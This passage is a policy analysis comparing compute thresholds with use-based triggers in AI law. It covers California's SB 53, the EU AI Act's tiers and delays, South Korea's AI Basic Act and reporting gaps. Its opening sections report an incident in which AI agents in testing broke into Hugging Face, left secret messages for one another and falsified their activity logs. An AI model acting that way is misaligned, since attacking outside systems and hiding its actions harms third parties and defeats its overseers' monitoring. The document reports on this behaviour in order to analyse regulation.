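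The critics' preferred remedy would not have covered the intrusion either, because no employer, hospital or public agency was using the models to make decisions about anyone, and one of the models had not been released. A law could have applied only if it placed duties on the developer, whether based on the developer's use of compute or, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, on its research spending. Marcus's support for SB 1047 is easier to reconcile with these events.

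### California's reporting duty

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state frontier laws in force when the intrusion happened. OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train the two models, so outsiders can't confirm that either exceeds 10²⁶ operations. The dispute in California has been about what counts as a reportable incident. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, meaning the law's test for incidents.

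The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through the definition piece by piece. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth has no such requirement but sets three other conditions:

- the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring;
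- this happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour;
- it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

When they wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's investigation, published more than two weeks after Snow's testimony, found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and falsified parts of their activity logs. These findings make the condition about deception much easier to meet.

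KQED reads the exception for evaluations as covering OpenAI's test. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a controlled setting, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better. They think the condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small. A regulator could reply that hundreds of agents attacking an outside company together is the sort of warning the clause was written for. The state's emergency office has not taken that view, and a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

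The public therefore learned about the intrusion from Hugging Face, OpenAI's voluntary disclosures and investigators OpenAI chose to admit. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards. California's attorney general has since announced an investigation. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

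Changing or abolishing the compute threshold would not have made the intrusion reportable, because the narrow definition of an incident excluded it. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures, even if nobody was harmed, and would give regulators more visibility into unreleased models. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now wants part of this. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company has asked the state to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for serious incidents.

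### The European duties

In Europe, the duty to report serious incidents that comes with the presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP worked, though imperfectly. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before these became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By early September, the Commission had also confirmed that OpenAI had filed a formal report about the German wiki.

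A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no incident report about another security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office, which enforces these rules, was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* notes that the Act doesn't make entirely clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Virkkunen has said that the Commission learned of some incidents from the press.

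The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion. On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which included questions about security, outside testing and the monitoring of released models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. By mid-October the Commission had neither found a breach nor imposed a penalty. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the reports so far did not give the Commission an overall view, so it wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

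The Act may not have applied to these incidents. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions, and some lawyers think the exemption covers what happened. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official as saying that the rules don't apply during testing, but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

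Under the official's reading, a developer would have to report only after its containment had failed and the effects had reached Europe. A near miss, in which a model got out of its enclosure but staff stopped it in time, would probably go unreported, although regulators could learn nearly as much from it.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Critics who call the biological danger speculative would have a much stronger case if a larger version of Hong and colleagues' trial, using current models without their safeguards, again found no benefit. The trial would need enough participants to detect a doubling of the success rate, and some of them should have laboratory training. A clear rise in completed work would favour defenders of the thresholds, especially if it appeared only with models above a threshold.

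It is unclear how much of the danger from cyberattacks comes from models' capability and how much from their poor reliability. The UK institute's figures of 29.2 and 6.3 per cent don't separate the two, because a model completes an attack only if it both attempts something outside its instructions and succeeds. If testers also published the number of attempts, readers could see whether GPT-6 Astra exceeded its instructions more often than its predecessor or only succeeded more often when it did. Similar attempt rates at every level of capability would suggest that greater capability mainly makes the same fault more harmful, which favours examining the most capable models first. If better training nearly eliminated attempts, or properly configured test environments stopped almost all of them, the reliability-focused critics could reasonably say that the faults they emphasise were the main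 cause of the danger.

Incident reports could supply much of this evidence if they covered near misses and stated each model's training compute. If defenders of thresholds are right, almost all serious intrusions should come from models trained with more than 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. A series of comparable intrusions by agents built on much smaller models would be strong evidence against their view.

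## How one law can use both kinds of trigger

A legislature can put both triggers in one statute, which is useful because a use trigger would not have covered the models that broke into Hugging Face and no compute threshold covers the sepsis alarm. The EU AI Act has contained both triggers since its adoption in 2024, and so does South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026.

The European Act applies its use trigger to AI systems, meaning finished products or services with an intended purpose, such as software that ranks job applicants. It applies its compute threshold to general-purpose models, each of which may be a component of thousands of systems. One product can therefore come under both sets of rules, and complying with one set doesn't excuse anyone from the other.

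### High-risk uses in the EU Act

The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways an AI system can become high-risk, and neither depends on training compute. The first applies to AI that is a product regulated under product-safety law, or a safety component of one, if an independent body must assess the product before sale. The second applies to uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems* lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement among them. The other two are migration and border control, and courts and elections.

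The sepsis alarm would come under the product rules, because European medical-device law normally requires independent assessment of software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The Act therefore covers a system that Colorado's law largely exempts.

A system on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk of harm. To qualify, it must do one of the following:

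- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work a person has already finished;
- look for patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment;
- do preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people, for example by using their personal data to predict their behaviour, never qualifies for this exemption. The provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) decides whether the exemption applies and must document its reasons.

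The European Commission's *Employment* gives draft examples of where the boundary might lie. Software that schedules interviews or confirms that a lawyer belongs to the bar is exempt, but software that ranks applicants is high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because they use the ranking as a primary input. This approach is close to Colorado's and stricter than California's.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of the training data, keep technical records and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The provider must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, must follow the instructions, monitor how it works, and assign oversight to people with the training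 and authority to intervene. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use most Annex III systems.

These duties address overtrust more directly than Colorado's notices and reviews do, and unlike Colorado's law, they require someone to measure the system's accuracy. But the Act requires only "appropriate" accuracy and gives no figure. An engineer trained on Safety Integrity Levels would want to know how many sepsis cases an alarm may miss. The legislators left such details to technical standards, which were late.

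The reporting duty also covers ordinary failures that the American frontier laws leave out. The definition of a serious incident includes a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one person's death (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

### Systemic-risk models and the power to designate

Articles 51 to 55 of the Act contain the rules for general-purpose models, including the rebuttable presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII to decide whether to designate a model below that threshold. These criteria include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of registered users. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

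That number is low for a popular commercial model, so the criterion could bring in many models that a compute threshold misses. DeepSeek-V3, trained with about a third of the threshold compute, would be an obvious candidate if enough European businesses registered to use it. But reach is only one of the criteria, and the Commission still has to make an overall assessment. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission's research service, examines how to apply the reach criterion.

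The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so it couldn't designate a narrow system such as a sepsis alarm, even if every hospital in Europe used the same one. Designating a chatbot wouldn't require its medical advice to be correct, because the extra duties concern systemic risks. Someone who follows bad advice from a general chatbot at home therefore gets little protection from either tier, unless the provider has marketed the chatbot as a medical device.

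The Commission can change the threshold itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and member states can block. The threshold goes out of date quickly, and this makes it easier to correct than in California, where only the legislature can change the figure. As of 27 July 2026, the text still used 10²⁵.

### Passing information from the model to the system

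A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model can test the tool, but it may know little about how the model was trained or where it tends to fail. The Act therefore requires model providers to give these companies enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* points out that the model and the system may have different providers, and that duties may apply to both.

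The European Commission's *Article 25* adds two rules. Anyone who supplies a model or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access the provider will get. If a company turns an existing system into a high-risk one, it becomes the provider, and the original provider must normally give it the technical documentation, access for testing, and information on "known limitations and failure modes". The quoted phrase comes from the 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus.

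Suppose a start-up sells a résumé screener built on a frontier model, and the model's developer knows that it tends to favour whichever résumé it reads first. If the developer shares this, the start-up can shuffle the résumés, rank them several times and average the results. Otherwise, the start-up might discover the fault only after the screener had rejected hundreds of good applicants. This sharing of information is the main advantage of a single law with both triggers over two separate laws, because a reliability problem in a large model can end up in many small products.

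However, the original provider of a system need not cooperate if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one. A company can therefore avoid sharing what it knows about failures by forbidding the uses in which failures matter most, even though some customers will ignore the ban.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's use trigger covers "high-impact" AI. The law's list includes energy and drinking water, health care and medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, hiring and lending, eligibility for public services, and the assessment of school pupils. Companies that provide such systems must have a plan for managing risks, arrange human supervision, and explain their systems' results as far as technically feasible.

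The Act's implementing decree sets the compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the same as in the American state laws. A company whose system exceeds the threshold must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and be able to monitor and respond to safety incidents. Transparency duties apply to generative AI of any size. In *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Eichen describes the law as having three regulatory tracks.

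South Korea brought both triggers into effect on the same day, 22 January 2026. Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that officials called the safety duties for frontier AI a world first. That claim is doubtful, because the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025, though the Commission could not yet enforce them.

Enforcement has been deliberately light. The ministry in charge rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised flexibility and a temporary suspension of fines (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Korea's experience therefore shows that both triggers can start together, but it provides less evidence on whether a government can enforce both strictly.

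### Separate statutes in California

California regulates frontier models through SB 53 and has taken up automated firing in a separate bill. At the end of August 2026, the legislature passed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, by 28 votes to 10 in the Senate and 53 to 14 in the Assembly, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author. As passed, the bill would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire or discipline someone. If the system was the main evaluator, a person would have to review and corroborate the decision. Workers would also get notices and access to data, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026).

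SB 947 has no compute threshold, so it treats a simple attendance score and a frontier model alike. It covers only people who already have a job, so it doesn't protect an applicant whom a chatbot ranks last.

Separate statutes have a practical advantage in the United States, where Congress may preempt state rules on frontier developers while leaving states free to regulate how organisations use AI. If a federal law displaced SB 53, a state law on using AI to fire workers could survive. The disadvantage is that the two laws are not connected. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish information about catastrophic risks, but not to tell the maker of workplace software how often the model misreads a performance record.

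### Three systems under three kinds of law

The table compares three systems under a compute-only law modelled on SB 53, a use-only law modelled on Colorado's replacement Act, and the EU Act. The systems are a regression that flags benefits claims for fraud checks, a small speech-transcription model in a hospital, and a frontier chatbot that a recruiter uses without telling her employer.

| System | Compute-only law | Use-only law | EU AI Act |
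|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits-fraud regression | **Requires:** nothing. **Misses:** the whole system | **Requires:** nothing of a state agency, which is exempt. **Misses:** wrongful flags | **Requires:** risk management, stated accuracy, human oversight and a rights assessment, from December 2027. **Misses:** harsh rules on repaying benefits |
| Small transcription model in a hospital | **Requires:** nothing. **Misses:** invented text | **Requires:** at most a general notice. **Misses:** invented text | **Requires:** little for plain transcription; full high-risk duties from August 2028 if the product is a medical device that needs independent assessment. **Misses:** invented text in plain transcripts |
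| Frontier chatbot used informally by a recruiter | **Requires:** a safety framework and incident reports from a large developer. **Misses:** unfair rankings | **Requires:** notice, an explanation and a chance of human review from the employer. **Misses:** use that nobody discovers, and dangers before release | **Requires:** evaluation and risk reduction from the model's developer now; high-risk duties for the chatbot's provider or the employer from December 2027. **Misses:** use that nobody discovers |

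The benefits model is the clearest example of what a use trigger adds. Statewatch's *Annex I* shows that Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. The draft examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* include software that flags applications for possible fraud, even when an official investigates afterwards, because a flag can itself lead to delay or suspension. The model would probably also count as profiling, which would rule out the exemption, so a system like the Dutch one would be subject to the full duties.

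An agency with a very simple model might still argue that the model isn't AI. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the Act's definition of AI exclude some uses of linear and logistic regression, in a passage about mathematical optimisation. The argument looks weak for a model that uses past cases to learn which claimants to investigate, but a court may have to settle the question.

The hospital transcriber is harder to classify. The Commission's draft examples exempt software that only transcribes emergency calls, and a tool that transcribes and summarises a benefits interview if the official was present and can check the summary. The second exemption assumes that the official will check it, but invented sentences like Whisper's are easy to miss. Human review also becomes less reliable as people come to trust a system, for example after reading a hundred accurate summaries.

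A transcription product that does more than write down words may be treated differently. Tandem Health (2025), which sells an AI "scribe" that drafts clinical notes, wrote that its product was in Class I, the lowest class of medical device, and so was not high-risk under the AI Act. Sweden's Medical Products Agency later inspected the product and concluded that it belonged in at least Class IIa, according to Tandem Health's *MDR Class I is not enough for an AI medical scribe*. The agency noted that the software organises and interprets clinical information that later informs treatment. A Class IIa device needs independent assessment, so the higher class would make the scribe high-risk, even though its training compute hasn't changed.

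### The recruiter's chatbot

Whether the recruiter's chatbot is high-risk depends on what its provider has told customers. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a broadly marketed system as intended for high-risk uses unless the provider consistently excludes them. Excluding them only in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or advertising promoted them. This test is stricter than Colorado's exemption. The guidelines were still a draft in May 2026 and would not bind a court.

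If the provider has properly excluded hiring, the recruiter's employer may take on a provider's duties, because these fall on anyone who changes a general-purpose system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. One recruiter pasting in 400 résumés could then make a small company responsible for risk management and technical documentation of a chatbot it didn't build, with no right to the original provider's help. The employer could argue that the purpose never changed, because the Act defines intended purpose by the provider's own documents and treats other foreseeable uses as misuse. But applicants would then go without the protection that the provider of a purpose-built screening tool would owe them.

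*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that systems can move between the Act's risk tiers when people put them to new uses. The Commission is preparing separate guidance on this. The same difficulty arises in Colorado's law, which has no compute threshold, because it comes from trying to assign a purpose to a product that has thousands of them.

The compute tier helps a little, because the developer of a frontier chatbot must document and evaluate the model whether or not anyone admits to using it for hiring. Those evaluations concern systemic risks, so they may not reveal that the chatbot ranks older applicants lower, but a regulator investigating a complaint would at least start with a documented model and a known developer.

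### Whether one tier delays the other

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The duties for Annex III uses were due to start on the same day, but the Omnibus postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and postponed those for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. This looks like what the critics feared, because for those 16 months the Commission can question the developer of a frontier chatbot about systemic risks, while the provider of a benefits-fraud model has none of the Act's high-risk duties. Data-protection law and the Act's bans on certain practices still apply.

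The European Commission's official account was that consultations in 2025 had revealed "implementation challenges". Its proposal mentioned delays in appointing national authorities and a lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, had missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for finishing the standards. A company that follows an official standard can presume it meets the matching legal requirement. Without one, the maker of a sepsis alarm would have to guess what "appropriate" accuracy means and risk a fine if it guessed wrong.

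Civil-society groups disputed that the changes were technical. In November 2025, more than 100 organisations, including European Digital Rights (EDRi), called the wider Omnibus package a historic rollback of digital rights. That package also proposed changes to data-protection law. Critics of the delay object that people already subject to these systems have to wait longer for protection.

The delay could also exempt some systems indefinitely. The Act generally covers high-risk systems put on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission's May draft still put the cut-off at 2 August 2026. If it moves with the new start dates, a private employer could keep using a hiring tool bought in 2027 without its provider ever having to meet the high-risk requirements.

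Late standards explain only part of the postponement. They are a good reason to delay enforcing accuracy requirements, but the Omnibus also postponed duties that employers can meet without a technical standard, such as telling applicants that software ranked them or putting a trained person in charge of the software. The Commission had first proposed linking the start to the availability of standards, with the present dates as the latest possible ones. Parliament and the member states made a political choice to fix the dates instead, so companies keep the extra time even if the standards arrive early.

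The compute tier did not necessarily cause the delay. The model rules needed no harmonised standards, because the Commission and outside experts had drafted a code of practice for them by July 2025. They also applied to far fewer companies and had one main regulator, whereas the high-risk rules needed standards bodies, independent assessors and authorities in 27 countries. The same Omnibus banned two more practices, which suggests that legislators had not lost interest in harmful uses. *Digital Omnibus on AI* stresses that the Omnibus did not withdraw any rule already in force.

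Experience elsewhere also suggests that use-based rules are slow to take effect even where there is no compute threshold alongside them. Colorado, which had no threshold, delayed its 2024 Act and then replaced it with a weaker one before enforcing either. The EU has extended the transition to its 2017 medical-device rules into 2027 and 2028, largely because there were too few independent bodies to assess the products. South Korea has both triggers and started them at the same time.

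The critics' best evidence comes from California. In October 2025, about two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed SB 7, an earlier version of the No Robo Bosses Act. Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports that he shared the concerns of the bill's author but found the rules overly broad. He may have felt freer to veto one AI bill after signing another, but the reason he gave doesn't depend on SB 53. The legislature passed a new version within a year, so the frontier law evidently hadn't made legislators complacent.

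The Commission may also have held up the high-risk rules. It issued guidelines on general-purpose models in July 2025, shortly before the rules for those models took effect. It was due to publish guidelines on high-risk uses by 2 February 2026, but had only a draft in May. If the same officials worked on both, the work on general-purpose models might have delayed the high-risk rules by some months. Staff records could show whether they did, although the missing standards and national authorities would still have caused a delay.

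### Overlapping duties and divided regulators

Combining the triggers creates some duplicate work. A hospital's AI scribe may need to satisfy both medical-device law and the AI Act, and if it runs on a general-purpose model, the model's developer must prepare its own documents. Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG (2025), allows the same independent body to assess a device under both laws. The Omnibus goes further and requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 which AI Act requirements it can limit for products whose own safety laws give at least equal protection.

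This overlap comes mainly from adding the Act's use rules to older product laws, and abolishing the compute threshold would barely reduce it. The two AI tiers overlap less, because the developer evaluates the model once and the companies that build on it evaluate their own products. The Act doesn't require those companies to repeat the developer's tests for dangerous capabilities. Duplication would be a larger problem if it did.

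Divided enforcement is a more serious weakness. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most high-risk systems. If job applicants in Spain complained about an AI screening tool, the Spanish authority could examine the tool and the employer's oversight, but the cause might be in a model that the AI Office supervises. The two offices would have to share evidence quickly while dealing with a company that may prefer to blame another part of the supply chain.

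Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus gives the AI Office a larger enforcement role. The Office's responsibilities include systems whose provider also built the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot. This should help with the recruiter's case, because one office can examine both the model and the product. But the same staff will work on both tiers, so an urgent investigation into escaped agents could delay one into unfair rankings. The danger that one concern will crowd out the other is therefore more realistic during enforcement than it was when the EU wrote the rules.

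Staffing was a concern before these changes. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) described the Commission as under-resourced, and many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing their authorities. A government could reduce competition between the tiers by giving each its own budget and publishing how many staff work on each. Fees from frontier developers could pay for the model tier, much as New York charges large developers for its regulator, leaving public money for inspecting benefits systems and hiring tools.

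The obstacle to using both triggers is therefore mostly political and administrative. The European and Korean laws show that a legislature can put both in one statute without contradiction, and the hardest legal question, what a general chatbot is for, would remain without the compute threshold. In August 2026 the EU lacked finished standards, authorities ready in every country, and the political will to start the simpler duties on time. It could have required employers to tell applicants about automated ranking from that date and delayed the accuracy rules until the standards were ready.
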